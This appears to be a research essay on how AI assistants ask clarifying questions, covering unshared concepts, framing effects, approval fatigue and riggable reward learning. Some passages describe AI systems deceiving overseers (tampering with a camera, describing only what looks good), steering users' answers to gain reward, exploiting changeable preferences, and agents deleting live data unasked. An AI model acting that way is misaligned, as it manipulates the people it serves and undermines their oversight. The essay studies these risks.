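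An explanation can do well on this test and still mislead a human reader. For a word that stood for incorrect answers, the compiled explanation recommended random words, incomplete sentences, spelling mistakes and refusing to engage. It moved Gemma even further towards wrong answers than the training examples did, but a reader would think the word meant gibberish. If an assistant asked, "Would you like a lack answer?", another model might well understand the question better than the user. Because "lack" is an ordinary word, the user would also have no reason to ask what it meant, as they might with an unfamiliar, invented word.

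Later work has mostly built words for machines to use. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) explores new words that each encode a skill, so that a model can combine skills without any change to its weights. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tie a harmful behaviour to a new word during training and delete the word before release, so that no user can type it. In one test, a model trained with an ordinary English label gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed that label, compared with 0.1% for the deleted word. The technique is useful because people can't use the word, but an assistant asking a clarifying question needs words that people can use.

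### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can acquire a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. To find its concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it chose in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a simple direction in the network's internal activity along which the chosen line scored higher at every step, and treated that direction as a candidate concept.

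Then they filtered the candidates. For each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version about the concept's positions, trained it on examples, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because those concepts weren't consistently easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

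Four grandmasters, who all hold or have held world championship titles, took part in the final stage. They solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
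| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

This is a small study with no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for odd moves in general, but think players this experienced would be less prone to that. The results also don't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers tried only concepts that another neural network had already learned. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas, or useful in only one position, but some may have been impossible to teach.

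*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a failure that is particularly relevant to asking. It involved a concept that values space above material. In the first round, a grandmaster chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero and scored a point, but missed the quiet queen move that belonged to the plan, saying afterwards that "it didn't occur to me". In the last round, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could answer with a rook move that held on to extra material. AlphaZero's calculations treated the rook as badly placed there. The grandmaster had agreed with AlphaZero's move in the first round but understood the position differently, and a yes to "Gavagai?" can hide the same kind of difference.

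Learning three or four concepts took each of these players 36 to 48 difficult puzzles. The owner of a folder won't take a course before answering a question about it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, hope conversation could make the teaching more efficient. In their proposal, the model tracks what a learner knows and introduces a new concept in steps, with exercises just beyond the learner's current ability. They warn that this suits high-stakes cases less well if the model might be deceptive, because a conversation can miss important behaviour. High-stakes cases are also where people most need to understand what an assistant is asking.

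### Putting the assistant's model into human words

The assistant in the archive example knows which distinction it can't express. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the reverse problem, where the person has a word for something but the AI's model may contain nothing that matches it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera will show after each, and carries out one whose footage looks good to people. Some footage would look good because the AI had tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake, so the owner would like to ask whether the diamond is still there.

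If an AI's model records what is at every point in space, translating it into human terms might be easy, because a short program could search those points for a diamond. But the model might divide the world up in some other way, which Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. For instance, an AI might predict events from strange principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. The researchers worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's workings may have no short explanation.

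Training the AI to answer in plain English might not fix this. People can only grade its answers in cases they can check. In those cases, an AI that translates its own knowledge gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe, so grading can't be used to distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading.

A clarifying question has the same weakness, because it usually contains a description. For example, an assistant might ask, "Shall I merge these folders? Everything else will stay as it is." If training rewarded the assistant for descriptions that people judged accurate, it may have learned to describe how the archive will look to them, rather than everything that will change. The owner could then approve the merge without knowing about changes they can't see. Asking "Are you sure nothing else will change?" won't expose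 the problem, since the same training shaped the assistant's answer.

### Asking permission when the person cannot judge

Designers could require the assistant to check with the person before it does anything that might be bad. That rule can fail in several places. The assistant has to flag everything that really is bad, and the person has to recognise which of the flagged actions are bad. And if the assistant learns to avoid whatever resembles past refusals, it may be left with harmful plans that the person doesn't recognise as harmful. Someone who has refused several deletions may see nothing wrong with a reorganisation that breaks every link to the same files. (Too many flags would bury the serious ones, and an assistant might also learn to influence the answers. Later sections cover both.)

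The assistant also has to explain why it flagged the plan, which is hard when the person lacks the relevant concept. "This plan may be bad because z is 0.9" is true but useless. A Go professional has the same trouble explaining to a beginner why a move is bad, and the beginner can only agree on blind trust. AlphaGo's judgments would be similarly hard to explain to the professional.

Asking a person to approve a plan doesn't improve the decision if they can't tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose one flagged plan in ten is bad, a bad plan scores −40, a good one scores 10, and doing nothing scores 0. Carrying out every flagged plan averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. A person who blindly approves 60% of them averages 3, and no rate of blind approval averages more than 5. If a bad plan scored −400, carrying them all out would average −31, so it would be best to forbid flagged plans. In both cases,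 a fixed rule does at least as well as asking and takes up nobody's time. Asking also leaves a record that a human approved the plan, which could make it look safer than it is.

The person may still know something useful about the stakes. If auditors are coming on Monday, the owner of the archive won't want to risk anything this week. So the assistant could leave out z and ask, "There's about a one-in-ten chance that this will make the archive harder to use, in a way I can't explain. Shall I go ahead?" Anyone can answer that sensibly. But the question works only if the one-in-ten estimate is about right and "harder to use" covers the harm the assistant has in mind.

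### Coining a name together

People often manage to communicate about things they have no word for. In their 1986 study, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated students in pairs with a screen between them. Both students had the same twelve tangrams, abstract figures made from geometric pieces, and one had to tell the other how to arrange them. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

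At first, the student giving directions used about 41 words per figure. One described a figure as like a person who is ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. Over the rounds this description shrank to "the ice skater", and by the sixth round the average was about 8 words per figure. Psychologists call settling on shared terms in this way "lexical entrainment". For each name, one student proposed a description and the other accepted it or improved on it.

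Language models also seem able to coin shared names for concepts among themselves. *KoAGE* (2026) simulated communities of models, and with proprietary models from 2025 and 2026, a shared name emerged in 65–100% of cases. The concepts all came from recent Korean slang, though, so people had already noticed and named them.

Both students could also see the figures, whereas the owner of the archive can't see z. "The ice skater" only had to pick out one card from twelve. If the assistant and the owner agreed to call high-z archives "woven", the owner still couldn't tell which archives the word applied to. The word would become useful once the assistant found a way to show the owner z.

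### Showing instead of telling

The obvious way is to set up both archives and let the owner use each for a week. Like the diner with two bowls of broth, the owner may simply prefer one. Schut and colleagues also taught their grandmasters by example. The great advantage of this method is that nobody has to put the concept into words.

Examples are hard work for the person, however. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2021) argue that communicating only through raw data such as images and videos overloads people, and suggest that this may be why humans evolved symbolic language. They also point out that a system may explain someone's choices with the concepts it already shares with them and fail to notice that it needs a new one. For example, if archive A also has a tidier top folder, the assistant may conclude that the owner likes tidy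 top folders. They suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about what it has learned from people.

The assistant could instead describe the consequences of each plan, which the person may understand even when the cause is obscure. This can work well, as one of the chess puzzles shows. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the same square. Any beginner can see that the pawn has moved. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the advanced pawn left the enemy king exposed, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. After reading these calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever".

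Chess suits this method because the consequences arrive within a few moves and everyone agrees on what winning is. The effects of rearranging an archive may take years to appear. The assistant must also decide which consequences to show, and its choice can hide the distinction. Suppose it shows the owner a picture of each archive, the number of files, and the average time needed to find ten common documents, none of which depends on z. The owner says, "They look the same to me. Either is fine." The assistant records that the owner doesn't mind which plan it uses, but the owner has only said that they don't mind which of two identical displays they get. If D(A) and D(B) are the displays for the two plans and D(A) = D(B), no reaction to them can reveal a preference between A and B. The diamond's owner has the same problem if footage of a fake looks exactly like footage of the real diamond.

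One could test for this by giving the displays to another AI and asking it which plan produced each one. If it can't tell, the translation has dropped the distinction. Even if it can, the owner may still see no difference, just as "lack" meant something to Gemini but nothing to people.

### Concepts that many minds might share

A more hopeful reply is that gaps like this should be rare. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds will tend to arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, because the world makes certain summaries useful. For example, any creature that has to predict where things will go would benefit from something like the concept of a solid object.

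AlphaZero offers some support. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts, though it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues later found their unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero too, so a system can share many concepts with people and still have some that people lack. As a crude estimate of the difference, they found that in one layer of the network, positions from human games spanned 7,857 dimensions and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269, about 5% more. Chess is a closed world with fixed rules, so these findings are only weak evidence about offices.

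Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that the remaining gap will close as models improve. They argue that it may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but that machines that surpass people will probably widen it again. They add that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's response, for reasons people still can't follow.

Even a very large overlap between an assistant's concepts and a person's might help less with clarifying questions than with most communication. The assistant needs to ask when two readings of an instruction lead to different actions, not when its concepts and the person's agree about what to do. The concepts they don't share will therefore turn up more often in its questions than among its concepts as a whole. People can also share an abstraction without having a word for it, as they long did with umami. If z is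 a natural abstraction, the owner of the archive should find it fairly easy to learn from good examples, but they would still have to learn it before they could say which plan they wanted.

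## How the wording of a question shapes the answer

An assistant that teaches the archive's owner about z has to choose the examples, and its choice may affect which archive the owner comes to prefer. Similarly, the wording of a question in ordinary words can change what people say even when they already know what they want, and the question can create a preference when they don't. Being asked can also make people check the assistant's work less carefully afterwards, whatever they answered.

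Steering means changing a person's answer by the choice, wording or options of a question, on purpose or not.

### Changing what people report

In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other, replacing "hit" with another verb for some participants. According to Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer*, the average estimate was about 41 miles an hour for "smashed", 39 for "collided", 38 for "bumped", 34 for "hit" and 32 for "contacted". The verb changed people's answers even though the cars had a definite speed and everyone had seen them.

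Replications have given this famous result little support. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one attempt, a 2017 study that used a collision in sport and found no effect of wording. Because that study didn't use a car crash, it doesn't refute the original, but the exact speeds deserve little weight.

If a person's preference is settled, an assistant can in principle allow for a slanted question. Suppose the owner of the shared folder knows whether they want to keep some old drafts, and the assistant thinks both answers are equally likely. A plain question would get a correct answer 90% of the time, but the assistant asks, "Shall I get rid of the leftover drafts?" Of the owners who want the drafts gone, 98% say yes, but so do 40% of those who want to keep them. After a yes, the probability that the owner wants them gone is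 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.40), or 71%. After a no, the probability that the owner wants to keep them is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02), or 97%. An answer that goes against the slant is therefore much better evidence than one that goes along with it. It would be a mistake to treat the yes as 90% reliable, and the assistant can avoid that mistake only if it knows roughly how strong the slant is.

### Creating a preference

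Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

| Description | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% (200 saved) | 28% (one-third chance of saving all 600, otherwise nobody) |
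| Deaths | 22% (400 die) | 78% (one-third chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600) |

Both rows describe the same two programmes, so psychologists call the difference in people's choices a framing effect. In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so saving 200 for certain looks attractive. Likewise, 600 deaths don't feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so the gamble looks better than 400 certain deaths.

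This result has replicated well, though the effect is usually smaller. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% chose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and 41% when they read about deaths, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original. *Online panels in social science research* reports corresponding figures of 74% and 41% among workers on the website Mechanical Turk. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* found the effect during a real epidemic too, slightly larger than in an earlier replication by many laboratories.

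Presumably few of the students had a view on the two programmes before they read about them, so the description probably helped to create their preference. Loftus and Palmer's verbs, by contrast, changed people's reports of something they had seen.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. He and Sarah Lichtenstein showed in 1971 that people may choose option A over option B but give B the higher score on a numerical scale. If people were consulting a stable ranking, both methods should give the same order.

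*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to the ratings that developers use to train AI. It also cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when he asked them the same political question at different times. These people may have had no opinion and answered out of politeness. Adding an "I don't know" option to surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

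Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in two sets of ratings. One person scored the same routine greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 out of 100, though the requests differed only in technical phrasing. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The rate was 24% for the reactor pair but only 5% for a pair of harmless questions about where bank executives had studied, so wording may matter more when the judgement is harder.

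The researchers decided for themselves which requests meant the same thing, and other people might disagree. Their own survey on wording had only 15 participants, too few to add much to the evidence from the larger datasets. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

### Options, order and defaults

The owner of the shared folder has never decided whether the spring project counts as finished, because its client has only recently asked about a second phase. This is the kind of case that open texture produces. The assistant could ask about it in several ways, each accurate, and each would probably get a different result:

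| What the assistant writes | What probably happens |
|---|---|
| "The spring project ended in May. Shall I delete its files?" | The owner thinks about the end date and says yes. |
| "The spring project's client has been in touch. Shall I keep its files?" | The owner thinks about the client and says yes. |
| "Shall I delete, archive or keep the spring project?" | The owner picks the archive as a compromise. |
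| "I'll delete the spring project on Friday unless you object." | The owner reads this on Monday. |

None of these wordings mentions a separate subfolder for dormant projects, which the owner might have preferred. The order of the options can also matter. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that the order in which people see information influences their choices, and a busy owner may stop at the first option that sounds acceptable. A default, like the one in the last row, takes effect if the owner doesn't reply, so it most affects people who have no view or no time.

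How the assistant divides a decision into questions also affects the answer. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices on the same page. In one, 84% preferred a certain gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750. Most people (73%) chose both of these, which together gave them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they won or lost. Only 3% chose that pair. When another 86 people were shown the combined versions, all of them chose the better one.

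An assistant that asks about one subfolder at a time could likewise collect sensible answers that add up to a plan the owner would not have chosen. It could reduce this risk by showing the owner the whole plan before acting.

### Checking less after being asked

Even when a question is worded fairly and the answer states exactly what the person wants, the question may affect how they treat the work that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock, renting a flat or arranging a group dinner.

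Each decision had three parts, each with one firm requirement and one open preference. For the lock, one part required installation within a week but left open whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout.

Half of the participants received the assistant's plan straight away, based on preferences the system picked at random. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the plan followed their answers. Each participant received three plans, of which one was sound and the other two each broke one requirement. For example, a plan might respect someone's wish to install a lock themselves but choose one that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find every fault by comparing the plan with the requirements. They either accepted the plan unchanged or said which parts to change.

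| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| All plans accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty plans where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
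| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for naming the fault. Participants' general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, so people who had answered questions seem to have felt only that this particular task needed less checking.

People who had answered questions were more likely to accept a faulty plan when the fault was in a part they had been asked about (60%) than when it was in the other part (43%). They also named the fault less often, in 23% of these plans compared with 37%. The questions had never covered the requirements themselves. For example, someone who had said they would install the lock had settled who would do it, but apparently felt they had settled the delivery date too.

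Some of the extra acceptance is a benefit. Without questions, the plans followed random preferences, so people had good reason to want changes. When questions were asked, requests for a different option on grounds of taste fell from 19% of plans to 11%. The shorter reviews are harder to count as a benefit. People who were asked questions also spent less time reviewing sound plans (53 seconds, compared with 76), so dealing with faults doesn't fully explain why the other group was slower.

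These figures give a rough test of whether asking is worthwhile. If people accept 39% of faulty plans when the assistant asks no questions and 52% when it does, asking must cut the number of faulty plans by a quarter just to keep the number accepted from rising. An assistant that makes faulty plans 10% of the time without asking would have to lower that rate to 7.5% by asking.

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is that completing a question-and-answer exchange makes people feel they have reached a mutual understanding, as in Clark and Brennan's account of grounding. The other is that people check a plan less carefully when it visibly follows their own choice. Both predict more acceptance near the topic of a question, and the experiment can't separate them. A later study could collect preferences on a form a week beforehand, so that the plans fit people's wishes without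 the assistant asking anything. Familiarity with the topic may also have made the plans quicker to read.

The system assembled each plan of about 200 words from paragraphs that language models had written in advance. Nobody in the study had to live in the flat or pay for the lock, and people might check more carefully when their own files are at stake. But the faults were also easier to check for than they would be for the owner of a shared folder, because participants had a list on the same screen. An owner who has just answered "by project" may skim the list of files to delete and miss the contract template.

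### When an assistant gains by steering

An assistant can steer a user's answer by accident, but sometimes it also has something to gain by steering. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to follow and treats the answer as final. If the parent says banking, the child scores 10 for becoming a banker. If the parent says medicine, the child scores only 1 for becoming a doctor, because that is harder.

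Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who wants the highest score asks the mother, because this gives 9 even after a penalty of 1 for asking her, while asking the father gives 1. The child learns nothing from the answer and in effect chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask.

If both parents would say "doctor", a child who never asks remains undecided and counts each career as half right, so going for the money scores about 5, compared with 1 for following their advice. In a simulation, an agent avoided both parents and went for the money. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to the mother to hear an answer it already knew.

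Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the goal it will learn on average. A process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so asking reveals the goal without changing it. For instance, if a child's parents always agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks.

An agent can sometimes influence a process that is unriggable, meaning that the agent can't change the average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the average is the same. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

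The same reasoning applies to the shared folder if the assistant's score depends on carrying out whatever the owner says. Suppose sorting by date takes one command and scores 10, while sorting by project means reading every file and scores only 1 on average. The assistant has two possible questions:

- "Shall I sort by date, which is quick and reliable?" leads 80% of owners to choose dates, for an average score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2.
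- "Shall I sort by project, so that each client's files stay together?" leads 30% of owners to choose dates, for an average score of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7.

The assistant gains 4.5 points from the first wording without lying. It would not have this incentive if its score depended on what the owner wanted before it asked, because the score would then fall if it steered an owner who needs projects into choosing dates. Assistance games have this protection because θ is fixed and an answer is only evidence about it, though the assistant may still have reason to alter what the person sees in order to learn θ. Training with simulated people is similarly safe if researchers write down each person's goal beforehand and score the result against it.

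Ratings from real users offer less protection, because people give them after the conversation has already influenced them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant but accepted more faulty plans. Training that rewarded satisfaction could therefore teach a model to ask questions because they make users check less. The experiment didn't test whether any model had learned to do this.

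### Preferences that change

If the person's preferences can change, it is no longer clear which ones the assistant should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that these preferences, θ, are fixed. In its model, θ can change from one step to the next, and the AI's actions can alter it.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one -100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will always show him conspiracy theories if it has more than two steps, because the total becomes positive at the third step.

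Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the AI, it will keep giving him conspiracy content even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person's preferences should count. Each one either rewards influence that people might object to or is so cautious that the AI's best option in many situations is to do nothing.

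Clarifying questions can also change a preference. Suppose the owner of the folder wants the assistant to check before each deletion. The assistant asks about every file separately, and after a week the owner says, "Just use your judgement." The owner now sincerely prefers this, but a week earlier would have objected to an assistant that gained this freedom by asking tiresome questions. A score based on the owner's current wishes would reward the assistant for doing so.

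There is good evidence that covert influence is harder than this suggests. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert arguing moved views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved them by 21.

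This counts against the fear that assistants will gradually change people's beliefs, but it is less reassuring about clarifying questions. The participants already had a view on the policy, whereas the folder's owner has none on the spring project. An assistant also acts as soon as it gets an answer, so the wording of its question can affect the outcome even if it influences the person only for a moment. The wording of the disease problem changes many people's choices without any attempt to change their lasting views on epidemics.

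Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems reliably out-persuaded even world championship debaters, mainly by supplying more information faster. An AI may persuade people even without intending to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI without instructions to persuade gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, and their belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points. The study detected no difference between this AI and one that was trying to persuade. An assistant that puts a long explanation before its question might therefore steer the answer just by choosing which facts to include.

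Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. An assistant that stops clearing a folder until it gets an answer has a little more power, since the owner has to read the question to get the job done.

### Testing the remedies

An open question, such as "What would you like to happen to the spring project?", offers no options and no default, so the owner can answer with an idea the assistant never had. But it takes more effort to answer, and the owner may not think of an option such as the archive drive. The assistant also has to interpret a freer reply, so it may steer the outcome through its interpretation instead of its question.

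Kühberger describes a version of the disease problem, by James Druckman, in which the framing effect disappeared when the certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die." It isn't clear whether this was because people saw both descriptions or both numbers, but an assistant can easily supply both, as in "This deletes 40 files and keeps 12." It can also offer "I have no view" as an answer. Balanced options don't seem to prevent people from checking less afterwards, though, as they did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where every option came with a benefit and a drawback.

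Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether people answer consistently when someone repeats, rewords or reorders a question. If the owner says yes to "Shall I delete it?" and later to "Shall I keep it?", the assistant should treat neither answer as settled, and can move the files somewhere safe. The meta-analysis figures for the disease problem imply that at least 22% of people would give inconsistent answers if they answered the second question as though they had never seen the first. Real people may remember their first answer and stick to it. The method also misses anyone who misunderstands both questions in the same way. Because it takes more of the person's time, it makes most sense for permanent actions.

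A second system, whose score doesn't depend on the answer, could write the clarifying question. This would remove one incentive to steer the user toward a particular answer, but the wording could still steer the user by accident. The second system would also have its own incentive if its training rewarded satisfied users.

Armstrong and colleagues go further and make the answer something the agent cannot influence. An agent that must pursue whatever goal somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now has a reason to write the goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that person would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. In their simulation, the right goal was whatever the mother would have said, and an agent built this way pursued it without making a pointless trip. In the folder example, one could score the assistant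 by what the owner would have said in reply to a plain standard question. But nobody can observe that answer, and somebody would still have to word the question. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people in total, in which a short general warning gave some protection. One study was about conspiracy theories and the other two were about politics. In all three the AI was arguing a case, so the results may not carry over to a short question about files.

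Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should take extra care with the parts of a task it has asked about, since people are least likely to catch its mistakes there. They also suggest that it could show which requirements it has checked and prompt the person to compare the finished plan with them. The experiment didn't test these proposals. In the folder example, before asking for final approval, the assistant could point out that a running project still uses the contract template.

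### Why no wording is wholly neutral

Kühberger describes work by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, who argue that people tend to describe something by a property it has more of than expected. Someone who calls a glass half full probably expected it to be emptier. Likewise, "200 people will be saved" suggests that the speaker thinks 200 is a good result. On this view, people who respond to wording aren't irrational, because the wording carries information about what the speaker thinks.

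The owner of the folder may reason in the same way. "Shall I delete the spring project?" suggests that the assistant, which has read the files, sees a case for deleting it. Taking the hint could be sensible if the assistant has good grounds, but a yes given for that reason partly repeats the assistant's opinion. An assistant that treats it as independent evidence will become too confident.

The assistant could choose between "delete" and "keep" at random and tell the owner so. The wording would then reveal nothing about the assistant's opinion, but it would still direct the owner's attention to either the space gained or the files lost. Even if these slants cancelled out over many owners, each owner would still see only one wording.

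Even the choice of topic can affect what the owner assumes. If the assistant asks about the spring project but not the contract template, the owner may assume that the template is safe. A list of options also has to put one of them first, and the assistant needs a default in case no reply comes. It can at least choose one that is easy to undo, such as leaving the spring project where it is until the owner answers.

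## When asking defeats the purpose of delegating

People delegate a task to save their attention, or because the assistant knows how to do something they don't. A clarifying question gives part of the task back to them. If the assistant asks enough questions, the owner of the shared folder would finish sooner by clearing it out alone.

### How many questions a task can bear

Suppose the folder holds 400 files, and the owner would need 60 minutes to clear it out by hand. Writing the instruction takes 2 minutes and checking the result takes 10, so delegating saves 48 minutes if the assistant asks nothing. If the assistant asks n questions and each takes the owner c minutes, delegating still saves time as long as

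n × c < 48

If each question takes the owner 3 minutes to answer, the time saved by delegating is gone after sixteen questions. If each question also interrupts other work, and the owner needs 5 more minutes to get back into it, the saving is gone after six. Asking about every file separately would use more of the owner's time than not delegating, because even at 10 seconds a file the answers would take 67 minutes.

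A sensible assistant stops asking questions long before the break-even point. Suppose that without asking, it has a 25% chance of misreading the instruction, and a misreading takes the owner 40 minutes to fix. A 3-minute question that cuts the chance to 5% saves an average of 8 minutes of fixing. A second 3-minute question that cuts it from 5% to 2% saves only 1.2 minutes. By the value-of-information rule, measured here in minutes, the assistant should ask only the first question, even though the break-even point is fifteen.

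The time it takes to answer a question is a poor measure of its burden when people delegate because they lack knowledge. Someone who asks an assistant to repair a billing program probably can't say whether the program should lock the price table during an update. They could spend an afternoon learning about databases, which is the work they wanted to avoid, or they could guess, in which case the assistant gains nothing by asking.

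### Approving without reading

The break-even calculation is based on the assumption that the tenth answer is as good as the first. The best evidence against this assumption comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. These permission prompts are simpler than most clarifying questions because the user decides only whether the agent may go ahead.

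Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless, because a careful reader would also approve 97 commands in 100 if those 97 were harmless.

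An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that can replace the prompts, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

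The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic was also comparing people with its own product. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation for the missed commands, because testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though the testers who got that far may have included more of those who clicked quickly.

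Even so, the decline gives an assistant a reason to ask fewer questions. Suppose it takes 100 actions, with a few dangerous ones spread evenly among them, and the person catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the rest. If the assistant asks about every action, the person catches 11% of the dangerous ones overall. If it asks only about the ten actions it doubts most, the person catches 17% of the dangerous ones among those ten. Asking less is safer if those ten include at least two-thirds of all the dangerous actions.

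People do seem to read some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan offers more to disagree with, so some rejections are surely a matter of taste, but even those users must have read at least part of the plan.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. An agent that asks too often may therefore get less supervision than one that asks rarely.

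Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes. This is the closest Anthropic comes to measuring how much interruptions reduce output, but it calls for the same caution, because keen users may be quicker to adopt new features. More changes also don't always mean more useful work.

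### From approving to watching

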